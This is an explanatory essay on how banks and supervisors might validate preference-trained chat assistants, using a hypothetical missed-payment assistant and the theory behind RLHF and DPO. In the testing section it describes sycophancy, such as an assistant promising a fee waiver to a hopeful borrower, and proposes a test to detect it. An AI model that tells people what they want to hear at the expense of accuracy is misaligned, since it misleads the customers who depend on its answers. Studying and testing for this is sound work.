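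Canada has gone much further. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, released its model risk guideline, *Guideline E-23*, in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall notes that the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any model that processes input data to generate results. A reply about hardship plans is a result, so a Canadian bank cannot argue that its assistant falls outside the definition because it writes words rather than numbers.

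During the consultation, respondents asked OSFI how its expectations for generative AI models differed from those for traditional quantitative ones. In the letter accompanying the guideline, OSFI replied that it had added some special considerations for AI, but that the outcomes and principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". Respondents also asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left institutions to decide this through their own risk ratings, based on how they use the model.

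For model design, OSFI expects institutions to set standards for choosing conceptually sound methods, data and algorithms, and to have someone independent of the developers review the result. The data should be accurate, traceable, up to date, and representative of the people the model is meant for. Institutions should also document the role of expert judgement, "including which experts are involved and how their input affects the model output". OSFI does not mention preference training, but that phrase describes quite well what a validator would want to know about the raters who compared the assistant's answers. If the expectation applies to raters, which is an inference, a Canadian bank should find out who they were and how much their choices changed the assistant's behaviour.

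OSFI is more flexible about explainability, meaning how well people can understand why a model produced its output. Requirements may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers, and reviewers should confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". A bank that proposes a model whose workings nobody can inspect should consider whether it needs other controls. So OSFI does not rule out a chat model just because nobody can trace how it arrived at a sentence, but it does not say how much explanation would be appropriate for a reply to a borrower who has lost a job.

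Respondents told OSFI that some vendors would not share enough documentation, and suggested that it ask for less evidence about how vendors develop their models and rely more on review. OSFI did not lower its expectations, and left each institution responsible for getting adequate documentation. It also declined to give banks a general grace period for validating vendors' updates after deployment, although a bank may allow limited use of a model before validation is complete. If a chat vendor will not describe its raters, a Canadian bank will have to find other evidence, accept and justify the gap, or choose a different vendor.

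Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority, issued separate guidelines for AI on October 7, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over the life of an AI system take effect a year later.

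The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) summarises the November 2025 draft, whose controls covered data, explainability, testing and AI from outside suppliers, among other areas. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* explains that tests of generative AI were to pay more attention to false statements, harmful outputs, bias and data leaks. Developers were also to document their work in enough detail for an independent reviewer to understand it and potentially replicate it. For a preference-trained model, that could mean handing over the comparisons, the raters' instructions and the training settings. Few banks could provide these for a model they had licensed, and even with the records, repeating the training of a large model would cost far more than most validation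 budgets allow.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 has no separate rules for generative AI, but its definition of a model allows for qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, and for inputs based on expert judgement. A chat assistant can therefore fall within the principles, at least at the banks they cover, which are those with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. SS1/23 calls for a clear purpose and design, suitable data, and documentation of how developers used judgement. It treats a lack of explainability as one factor that can make a model more complex, and so deserving of closer review.

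These texts show that supervisors can apply general principles to generative AI before the technology settles, which weakens the American agencies' stated reason for excluding it. They are weaker evidence that the principles will work, because the Canadian and Singaporean requirements are not yet in force, so no bank there has had to show an examiner that a preference-trained model meets them.

### What banks have done with chat assistants

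Most American banks seem to have avoided the question when they first adopted these tools. In April 2026, a few days before SR 26-2 appeared, the Risk.net feature *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) described banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. A later Risk.net commentary, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, cites the publication's earlier finding that most banks had classified Microsoft's Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools rather than models. The 2011 guidance was still in effect, and this label allowed banks to give staff the tools without validating them. The label is plausible for an assistant that drafts emails but would be harder to defend for one that tells borrowers what they owe, even if both used the same underlying model.

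Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already validating foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which others build applications. They evidently disagreed with the head of AI at a large global bank, who told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model". Risk.net does not describe what the two banks' reviews covered. They may have examined how the vendors trained the models, or they may have tested only the answers and counted that as validation.

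Krishan Kumar Sharma, a senior vice-president who works on model risk at Citi, has proposed a fuller version of what such a bank might do. He published a six-part framework for generative AI in the *Journal of Operational Risk* three weeks before SR 26-2 appeared, and suggested that supervisors could base new guidance on it. Banks would formally classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. A bank could then no longer avoid a review by labelling a system a productivity tool.

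Sharma told Risk.net that foundation models are "difficult to validate in the traditional sense", and does not expect validation to be as thorough as it is for deterministic models. The aim is to identify problems such as false statements and opacity so that the bank can manage them. Sharma relies heavily on other controls, mainly people who check the output, but also a library of prompts that the bank has tested and approved. These controls suit a tool for employees better than the missed-payment assistant, because a bank can give its analysts approved prompts but cannot tell a borrower who has just lost a job how to phrase a question. The bank could have staff approve every reply, but that would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

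Sharma says the recommendation to validate chat models is based on real-time testing, but withheld the results for confidentiality reasons. The proposal is therefore useful mainly as the considered opinion of an experienced model risk manager. It does not show that a bank could use validation to determine whether a developer's choice of raters or training method was sound.

### Would these principles ever reject a model?

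Critics can object that principles loose enough to fit any model may never give a bank grounds to reject one. Every developer can give reasons for its choices, and every model has limits that someone can write down. If that is all conceptual soundness requires, a bank could choose a vendor first and assemble the justifications later. The official texts do not rule this out. OSFI allows a bank to approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has other safeguards, or if the people involved justify using the model anyway. In the United States, the agencies have promised not to criticise banks for departing from SR 26-2.

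Supporters could reply that the 2011 guidance was also general, and that validators turned it into tests that a model could fail. For example, validators came to treat it as a warning sign if a default model assigned more risk to a borrower whose income rose, although no agency had written such a rule. They did so because they had a theory of default and long experience with these models. Risk.net describes a similar process behind the 2011 guidance itself, in which supervisors let banks' practices mature and then codified them. Chat models may be at an earlier stage of this process.

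This reply is only convincing if banks can devise tests that a model has a real chance of failing, and define failure before they see the results. Suppose a vendor supplies 200 pairs of answers from its preference data, all to people asking for help with debts. The bank's hardship staff judge the same pairs without knowing which answer the vendor's raters picked. The bank decides beforehand that it will not use the model for borrowers in arrears if its staff disagree with the raters on more than 60 pairs. Staff who chose at random would disagree on about 100, so the threshold requires clearly better agreement than chance, but not perfect agreement. A vendor could fail this test even if it had good reasons for choosing its raters.

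The vendor could also refuse to supply the comparisons. A bank that followed the principles would then have to treat the missing records as a reason not to use the model for this purpose, unless it found other evidence about the design. The Consumer Bankers Association says such records are hard to get, so a strict bank might reject most of the chat models on the market.

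## The case for validating each use instead of the model's design

A bank that cannot get a vendor's training records can still test how well the model does one job. Many bank validators favour this approach and largely agree with the head of AI who told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model, because it can answer almost any question and the bank did not build it. The missed-payment assistant has a much narrower job, so a bank can write down what a good answer contains and count how often the assistant gives one.

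Three papers by practitioners set out methods for doing this. Tarun Joshi of Wells Fargo worked on two of them, and Agus Sudjianto, who worked on one, commented on the manuscript of another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

### Conceptual soundness when the vendor shares little

Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), seven Wells Fargo employees writing in a personal capacity, tried to fit generative AI into the 2011 guidance while it was still in effect. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* keeps the guidance's headings and lists six reviews under conceptual soundness and five under outcomes analysis. The table shows the six soundness reviews, and its right-hand column applies them to the missed-payment assistant, which the paper does not discuss.

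| Review | What the validator examines | Question about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literature and selection | Published work on the vendor's model, and the bank's reasons for choosing it | Do published studies report weaknesses that matter to people in debt? |
| Data quality | Privacy, sampling and labels in the data used to test or adapt the model | Do the test conversations include borrowers who fell ill or divorced? |
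| Specification | Prompts, settings and any further training | Why do the bank's instructions tell the assistant to state the fee first? |
| Explainability | Whether anyone can trace the facts in an answer to a source | Which document did the fee come from? |
| Fairness | Differences in the output between groups of people | Does it mention hardship plans to men and women equally often? |
| Benchmarking | Simpler or different methods | Would a menu of prewritten answers do as well? |

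Because vendors share "limited developmental details", the paper's first review has the validator read what others have published about the model's abilities, weaknesses and social effects, and check that the bank had good reasons to pick it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of a foundation model's training data because there is too much of it, so their data review concentrates on material the bank can inspect. For example, if the bank trains the model further on ideal answers, the validator checks that those answers are good, consistent and varied enough.

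This changes what conceptual soundness means. The validator of a credit default model asks why the developers chose their variables, but under this scheme the validator of a chat assistant mostly asks why the bank chose the vendor, the prompt and the amount of randomness. Those are design decisions too, and a careless prompt can make a good model perform badly. But the review doesn't cover the vendor's choice of raters. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention RLHF only as one way for developers to limit toxic language, so a validator could complete all six reviews without asking what kind of answer the raters preferred.

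Three of the six reviews also depend heavily on the model's output. Fairness testing and benchmarking compare answers, and tracing a fact to its source explains one answer at a time. Explaining the model as a whole is much harder, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues think it may require "a paradigm shift" in what counts as an explanation. They suggest that validators might instead profile the model by its behaviour on carefully chosen test questions. A soundness review would then consist largely of testing.

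The five reviews under outcomes analysis cover performance, robustness to changes in the input, weak spots, false statements and toxic language. Validators mostly compare an answer with the source material or with a person's opinion of it, and few of the reviews track what later happens to a customer.

The paper describes three automatic checks for false statements. In the first, a separate model checks whether the answer contradicts its source. In the second, the validator has the model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. In the third, a language model turns the answer's main facts into questions, answers them independently, and compares the results. The second check misses errors that the model repeats consistently, such as quoting the same wrong late fee every time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want people to read a sample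 of the answers to measure how often the automatic checks are wrong.

The proposed framework also relies on controls over use. A bank can restrict who uses the tool, limit it to one approved task, have experts review its answers, and screen its inputs and outputs. The paper warns that a tool carries more reputational risk when customers see its answers directly. It reports no trial results and describes the framework as likely to change substantially.

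### Writing, scoring and calibrating the tests

A few months earlier, *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had set out a much more detailed testing procedure. It concentrated on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a fixed set of documents and the model writes its answer from them. The missed-payment assistant could work this way, using the bank's fee schedule and hardship policies. A validator can test answers against those fixed documents, a reference that an open-ended chat model lacks.

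The procedure starts with the model's purpose, its limits and the ways it could fail. Software then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and shortens the lists to sort the passages by topic. The validator samples passages from every topic, and a language model writes questions based on them. Some questions need only one fact, while others require combining several passages or drawing an inference.

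Sampling by topic matters when some topics are rare. If 5 of the bank's 100 passages are about bereavement, a simple random sample of 20 passages would miss the topic about a third of the time. Sampling from each topic guarantees at least one question about it. But the questions cover only subjects the bank has written about, and borrowers may ask about others. If the bank has no policy for borrowers in prison, this step will produce no question about them. Sudjianto and colleagues partly address this by adding questions on subjects outside the documents, along with misleading information, spelling mistakes and slang.

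Next comes automatic scoring. The software measures whether the retrieved passages suit the question, whether the answer is grounded in them, whether it is complete, and whether it addresses what the user asked. For groundedness, it compares each sentence of the answer with every retrieved sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It keeps the best match for each sentence and takes the average:

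groundedness = (sum of each answer sentence's best match) / (number of sentences in the answer)

Suppose the assistant writes three sentences. The one stating the fee scores 0.93, the one giving the hardship team's number scores 0.90, and the one promising to waive the fee scores 0.33. The average is 0.72, which might look acceptable even though the assistant invented a promise that appears nowhere in the bank's documents. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore also look for the lowest-scoring sentence, which may be false.

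Embedding similarity can also miss factual errors. "The late fee is $25" and "The late fee is $35" are likely to have very similar embeddings, although only one can be right. The paper's second measure of groundedness is better suited to this problem because it uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

Sudjianto and colleagues prefer these measures to an LLM judge, which may share the misconceptions of the model it grades. They add that an opaque judge may not meet the standard of conceptual soundness that banks expect. The measures are only somewhat more transparent, because they use embeddings that also come from neural networks, but a validator can see which two sentences produced a score.

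A score of 0.72 means little until somebody connects it to human judgement. In the first of two calibration stages, people label a sample of answers as grounded or not, and a statistical model such as logistic regression estimates how likely a person is to call an answer grounded at each score. The second stage, conformal prediction, uses a separate labelled sample to decide when that probability is clear enough to act on. For each answer in this second sample, the software subtracts from 1 the probability that the first stage gave to the label the person chose. For 90% confidence, it then finds the value that about 90% of these results fall at or below.

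If that value is 0.7, the software keeps every label that has a probability of at least 0.3 for a new answer. An answer with an 85% chance of being grounded keeps only the label "grounded", because the other label has a 15% chance. An answer with a 60% chance of being grounded keeps both labels, so a member of staff should read it. Over many answers, the software should, at least 90% of the time, keep the label a person would choose. This guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble the labelled ones.

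Calibration again relies on human raters, but this time the bank can choose them, instruct them and ask them to explain their choices. The raters could be its own hardship staff. But the calibrated score only predicts the raters' opinions, so it will repeat any mistake they make consistently.

Finally, the validator looks for weak spots by breaking the scores down by topic, then by combinations of topic and question type. An overall average could hide the fact that an assistant does well on fees and on simple questions about hardship plans, but might do badly when a borrower asks how a plan affects a fee already charged.

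Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the method with charts of scores by topic and an example of calibration, but report no accuracy figures or sample sizes. The paper explains how a bank could run such tests but doesn't establish how many bad answers they would catch. All four quality scores measure how the question, documents and answer relate to each other. None measures whether a reply to someone who has lost a job is suitably frank or kind, and preference training probably matters most for qualities like these.

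### Describing behaviour as a distribution

A model can give different answers to the same question, so one good reply shows little. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (October 2026), Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose asking the question many times.

The validator fixes the task, model, prompt and settings, then runs the task repeatedly, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The validator then groups replies by meaning, and the share in each group describes the model's behaviour on that task. Next, the validator changes something, such as the wording or a detail about the user, and repeats the process. This requires no access to the model's inner workings or training data, so a bank can do it with a vendor's model.

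To compare two sets of results, Garcia-Lorite and Merino use a measure called total variation distance:

distance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the shares in each category)

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common.

In one of their two experiments, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a lightweight Google model to assess a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 a year and no missed payments. Debt payments were 40% of income, which made the borrower a medium risk under the rules in the prompt. They tried five wordings of the request, in sets of 100 runs, at three levels of temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The wording strongly affected the answers, although the facts and rules stayed the same, and some replies put the borrower in the high-risk category. Telling the model to review the ratio did not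 reliably help, and some of the alternative wordings made the results worse.

For one wording, the success rate depended on how the replies were scored. The model sometimes began with "High risk" and then corrected itself. Those replies were wrong if only the first classification counted, but every run was right if the whole reply counted. A validator of the missed-payment assistant would face a similar choice if the assistant quoted the wrong fee and corrected it two sentences later, since some borrowers would stop reading at the first figure.

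In the other experiment, they asked the same model to name the best music album ever, with 50 runs per condition. At the lowest temperature, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10% of the time. When they first told the model that the user was American, the shares became 36% and 64%, a distance of 0.54. When they let the model give a ranked list, it usually put *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* first, an album it never chose when it could name only one.

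The album experiment shows how a bank might measure a control, even though the question has no right answer. At the highest temperature, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 82% of the time. When the researchers added that the user disliked the album, giving the preference and the question in separate prompts, the figure fell to 4%, a relative reduction of about 95%. When they put both in a single prompt, the model never named the album in 300 runs. By analogy, a bank that tells its assistant never to promise a waiver should test both the wording and the placement of that instruction.

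These results come from one model on two tasks, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino caution against generalising from them. But in the borrower experiment, changing the wording produced errors even though the task had a clear right answer and only one small set of facts. A bank therefore has good reason to test many wordings before it relies on an average.

### Examiners who rank uses by consequence

The framework that the OCC issued to its examiners on November 4, 2026, follows a similar logic, though it does not bind banks.

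The OCC suggests ranking each use by its potential consequences, the system's autonomy, and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Controls and human oversight could then increase with the consequences of failure.

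Under this approach, a bank could use the same chat model for two jobs and rank each job differently. Summarising internal meetings would probably rank low. The missed-payment assistant would rank higher because a wrong answer could lead a borrower to miss a deadline for help, and higher still if the bank let it enrol borrowers in hardship plans without staff approval. How the vendor trained the model would have little influence on these rankings, although Morrison Foerster lists explainability and provenance (where a system comes from) among the factors a bank could consider.

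According to Morrison Foerster, a bank using the framework may also document the limits of a use by recording what the system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this again after a material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. These steps are optional, and the OCC expects to revise them as the technology and its uses change.

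The state supervisors' playbook that Pape reported on also has risk tiers, so state examiners may give some uses of AI more attention than others.

### Testing the missed-payment assistant

A bank could combine these methods. It would first specify that the assistant may explain fees, due dates and hardship plans and may pass cases to staff, but may not waive a fee, promise that staff will approve a plan, or advise on bankruptcy. It would then draw test questions from its policies, as Sudjianto and colleagues propose, and add real messages from past borrowers, because borrowers seldom use the language of policy documents.

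Suppose staff then send one message 200 times: "I lost my job and can't pay this month. What happens now?" They sort the replies by outcome and assign a cost to each kind of mistake. Garcia-Lorite and Merino calculate the expected loss by multiplying each outcome's share by its cost and adding the results. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Replies | Cost of each | Expected loss per reply |
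|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 184 | $0 | $0.00 |
| Correct, but omits hardship plans | 10 | $20 | $1.00 |
| States the wrong fee | 4 | $25 | $0.50 |
| Promises a waiver | 2 | $300 | $3.00 |

The expected loss is $4.50 per reply, and two-thirds of it comes from the 1% of replies that promise a waiver. The bank might respond by instructing the assistant to make no promises and then rerunning the test. If the promises disappeared but the assistant became so cautious that 30 replies left out hardship plans, the expected loss would fall only to $3.50, even though a count of promises alone would suggest complete success.

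The losses assigned to each mistake are the weakest part of this calculation. An omitted hardship plan might cost the bank very little but lead the borrower to lose a home, so the ranking of mistakes depends on whose losses the bank counts. Before seeing the results, staff would have to decide whose losses to count and which error rates would stop the launch.

The same method could expose sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, which preference training may cause. The bank would not need to know anything about the raters. Staff could compare the assistant's replies to a neutral question about the fee with its replies to a hopeful one, such as "You'll waive the fee, won't you?" If it promised a waiver in 1% of replies to the first and 15% of replies to the second, it would be showing sycophancy. None of the three papers proposes this test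 for preference training, but it follows naturally from comparing distributions.

Probably the best argument for validating the use is that what the assistant writes affects the borrower, whatever the raters preferred, and the bank can fix or withdraw a failing assistant without knowing why it fails. The tests are also fairly quick to repeat. When the vendor retrains the model, the bank can run the same questions again and compare the new distribution of answers with the old one, whereas a full review of the design might take months.

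### Cases that nobody tested

The main objection to validating each use is that good behaviour in tested cases may not show how the model will behave in others. For a model that predicts loan defaults, theory helps validators judge the untested cases. If the model's estimates are sensible for borrowers whose debt payments take 30% and 50% of their income, a validator has reason to expect sensible estimates at 40%, because the theory holds that risk rises with debt. No comparable theory explains which messages a chat model will treat alike.

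Garcia-Lorite and Merino's album experiment is a small example of the problem. When they told the model that the user loved music, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in all 150 runs across the three temperatures. When they told it only that the user was female, it named that album in 147 runs. When they gave it both details, it named *Rumours* in 12 of 150 runs, although neither detail had produced that album alone. A validator who had seen only the separate results would have expected *The Dark Side of the Moon* nearly every time. The effect was small and harmless, but a borrower's message can combine a lost job, a divorce, a second loan and a complaint, and a bank cannot test every combination.

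These experiments also differ from real conversations because the model started afresh each time and received at most a short introduction before the question. A worried borrower may send twenty messages, and an assistant that refuses to promise a waiver in its first reply might promise one in its tenth. A bank can test long conversations too, but the number of possible conversations grows with every message.

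The practitioners acknowledge much of this. Garcia-Lorite and Merino write that exhaustive validation is infeasible, that some failures may emerge only in use, and that rare answers may not appear in a limited number of runs. They reply that testing before release is still useful because it reduces uncertainty about "foreseeable behavior". They recommend controls while the model is running and continued validation afterwards, using records of real conversations as a source of questions for the next round of tests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would also narrow the problem by restricting a tool to its approved task.

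This reply works well for a tool that summarises calls for staff, who can check a summary before acting on it. It is less convincing for the missed-payment assistant. The bank can limit what the assistant is meant to discuss, but not what borrowers write. It could send unusual messages to staff, but software would have to recognise them, and that software would have untested cases of its own. The bank can find a new kind of mistake in conversation records only after at least one borrower has received it. The reply also depends on the model behaving in use as it did under test.

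Supporters could point out that default models have untested cases too. A bank that built its model on data from ten good years hasn't seen how it performs in a recession. But a validator can predict the direction of the error, because people who lose their jobs are more likely to miss payments and the data include few such people. The bank can hold extra capital against that error before a recession. By contrast, when a borrower asks the assistant something unlike any test question, the validator has much less basis for predicting whether the answer will be too harsh, too generous or wrong in some other way.

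## The case that the design cannot be shown to be sound

Developers have a theory of preference training, although no theory predicts how a chat model will handle an unfamiliar message. The training theory has one formula for how raters choose between answers and another for how the model should change in response. A validator can review both without seeing the vendor's data, just as they can review a default model's equation before looking at any loans. The sceptical argument is that the theory fails this review because its assumptions about raters are often false, and researchers have proved that the results can go wrong when those assumptions fail. The proofs are about AI in general, not banks, so this section's use of them in a soundness review is an inference.

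### What the developer optimises

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard formulas and derive DPO from them. Let r(x, y) be the score of reply y to prompt x. In this notation, the Bradley–Terry chance that a rater prefers A to B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that minimise this loss:

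reward-model loss = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected reply, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this step as logistic regression on differences in reward.

Next, developers train the language model against the scores. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the new model gives reply y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the same probability for a reference model, usually the version that came out of the imitation stage. RLHF looks for the p that maximises:

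RLHF objective = average of r(x, y) − β × D(p, q)

The average runs over the new model's own replies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p / q) over those replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply with the same probability, and grows as the new model more often gives replies that are rare from the reference model. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

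This problem has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. In theory, RLHF multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score.

To get DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution so that the score stands alone: r(x, y) = β log(p / q) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives:

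DPO loss = −average of log σ(β log[p(chosen | x) / q(chosen | x)] − β log[p(rejected | x) / q(rejected | x)])

DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so a vendor that switches from RLHF to DPO simplifies its training without answering any objection to the theory behind it.

### How a small error in the score grows

Suppose the reward model overrates replies that promise to waive the late fee by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The solution multiplies the odds of such a reply by e^(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If the missed-payment assistant would have promised a waiver in 1% of its replies with correct scores, it now promises one in about 7%.

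The same error is hard to see in the ratings. If two replies deserve equal scores but one is mistakenly scored 0.2 higher, the predicted share of raters who prefer it rises only from 50% to 55%. In 100 comparisons of that pair, chance often shifts the count by five. A validator could find the error by pooling many similar pairs, but would first have to suspect that waiver promises were being misscored.

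Raising β to 1 would reduce the factor from 7.4 to about 1.2. It would also weaken the effect of deserved leads, because the formula treats real and mistaken leads alike. A validator should therefore ask the vendor which β it used and how the model's behaviour changed at any other values the vendor tried. Real training may stop well short of the exact solution to which the 7.4 applies, so only tests can show how much scoring errors affect a finished model.

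### One score for each reply

The theory behind preference training assumes that each reply to a prompt has a single score, that raters share a standard, and that their choices show which reply is better.

The assumption of a single score can fail even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a borrower has lost their job, and raters compare three replies: a warm one, a factual one that states the fee, and one that hands the borrower over to the hardship team. A third of the raters rank them warm, factual, handover. Another third rank them factual, handover, warm, and the rest rank them handover, warm, factual. Two thirds of the raters then prefer warm to factual, two thirds prefer factual to handover, and two thirds prefer handover to warm.

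No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. For the model to predict that two thirds of raters prefer the warm reply to the factual one, the warm reply must score about 0.69 higher. The factual reply must likewise score about 0.69 higher than the handover. The warm reply would then score about 1.39 higher than the handover, and the model would predict that 80% of raters prefer it, when two thirds prefer the handover. Each reply wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

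When the three replies have equal scores, the exact solution keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. Even if the developer collected a million such ratings, the assistant would still choose among the replies as it did before. A reader of the vendor's documents would learn that raters had compared the replies, but not that the comparisons had no effect on how the assistant chooses among them.

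*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports that real preferences form cycles because different qualities can decide different comparisons. Tact might decide between the warm reply and the factual one, and usefulness between the factual one and the handover. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that, for general preferences, cycles become almost certain at a large enough scale. The proof doesn't establish how often a bank's own raters would produce a cycle, or whether the cycles would involve replies that matter.

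*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no single score matches the data, the fit finds the closest match that the Bradley–Terry model allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The developer's choice of which replies to compare therefore affects the scores even if no rater changes their mind. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who pay attention to only part of what they read, and finds that the closest match can reverse the ranking those raters would give after careful thought.

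Pukdee and colleagues also find that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the developer draws the winning and losing replies independently, for example from one generator of good replies and another of bad ones. But the developer has then decided which replies are good before any rater sees them, so the fit provides little evidence about human judgement.

### What a score means

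Even when a single score fits, the data do not fully determine it, because only differences between scores matter. Rafailov and colleagues show that shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount also leaves the best language model unchanged, so the shift is harmless for training.

The arbitrary shift in scores matters if a bank compares replies to different borrowers. A reply about a late fee might score 3.1 and a reply about a bereavement 2.4, but the second reply isn't necessarily worse. A bank that sent every reply scoring below 2.5 to its staff would be relying on an arbitrary cutoff. Choosing the highest-scoring of five replies to the same borrower avoids this problem, because the shift is the same for all five.

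*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies a more general setting in which people compare whole sequences of actions. It finds that several reward functions can fit the data, even when the data are unlimited. It also shows that the data reveal how much better one option is than another only because raters are assumed to make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If raters never made mistakes, their choices would reveal the order of the options but not how much they differ in value.

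This is a problem for RLHF because the exact solution depends exponentially on those distances. A validator can check the order of two replies by asking more people, but the distance between them comes partly from assuming the Bradley–Terry curve. Skalse and colleagues think people are unlikely to follow such assumptions perfectly.

### When raters disagree

The theory makes most sense if raters are all trying to report the same fact and occasionally make mistakes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such mistakes from disagreements over values. Fitting the most likely scores is an established way to recover a common truth from noisy reports, but people who disagree because they hold different values are not making mistakes. When raters compare two of the missed-payment assistant's statements of the late fee, they share a standard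 because one fee is correct. They may not share one when they weigh frankness against kindness, which is where preference training probably matters most.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when such disagreement comes from "hidden context", and the scores have enough freedom, the fit ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's income. A reply's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives.

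Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The fitted model reflects their preferences, so the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the poorer students lose information they badly need.

A lender could face the same problem. Suppose 80% of raters have never struggled with debt and find a reply one point less beneficial if it lists hardship plans, while the other 20% find it ten points more beneficial. Listing the plans adds 1.2 points of benefit on average, but the reply without them wins 80% of the comparisons. That gives it a lead of 1.39. With β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies its odds by about a million, so the assistant would almost never mention the plans.

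The result also depends on which replies the developer includes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so the fit favours red, although most people rank blue first. If the developer left out green, blue would beat red by three to two. A vendor could therefore change its model's behaviour by adding a reply that nobody ranks first to the comparisons.

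Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit still ranks replies by average benefit if disagreement follows the same reasonably ordinary pattern for every reply. The ranking can be wrong when disagreement is concentrated on some replies, as with the hardship plans. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so a better formula would not solve the problem by itself.

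Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define distortion as the best average benefit that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. Each user in their analysis follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, and a number k measures how consistently users pick what is better for them. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty in RLHF.) If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

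(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

At k = 5, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average benefit. For RLHF without the penalty, the expression is squared, which lowers the guarantee to about 16%.

The penalty can make matters much worse. In one example from Gölz and colleagues, a reply that is common in the comparisons is very rare in the reference model. The reward model fits the comparisons with that reply well but ranks two others in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the language model away from the common reply, so the model has to choose between the other two, and it picks the worse one. They show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with k, and that it has no limit if the developer does not choose the two replies in each pair independently. DPO has the same problem in their analysis.

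These are worst cases, and one of the researchers has since co-written a more favourable analysis. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential result for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how high or low a score can go. Like the earlier example, it focuses on the mismatch between the replies that raters compared and the replies that the model gave before RLHF. A validator could ask a vendor about both clipping and this mismatch, but neither analysis measures the loss in an actual product.

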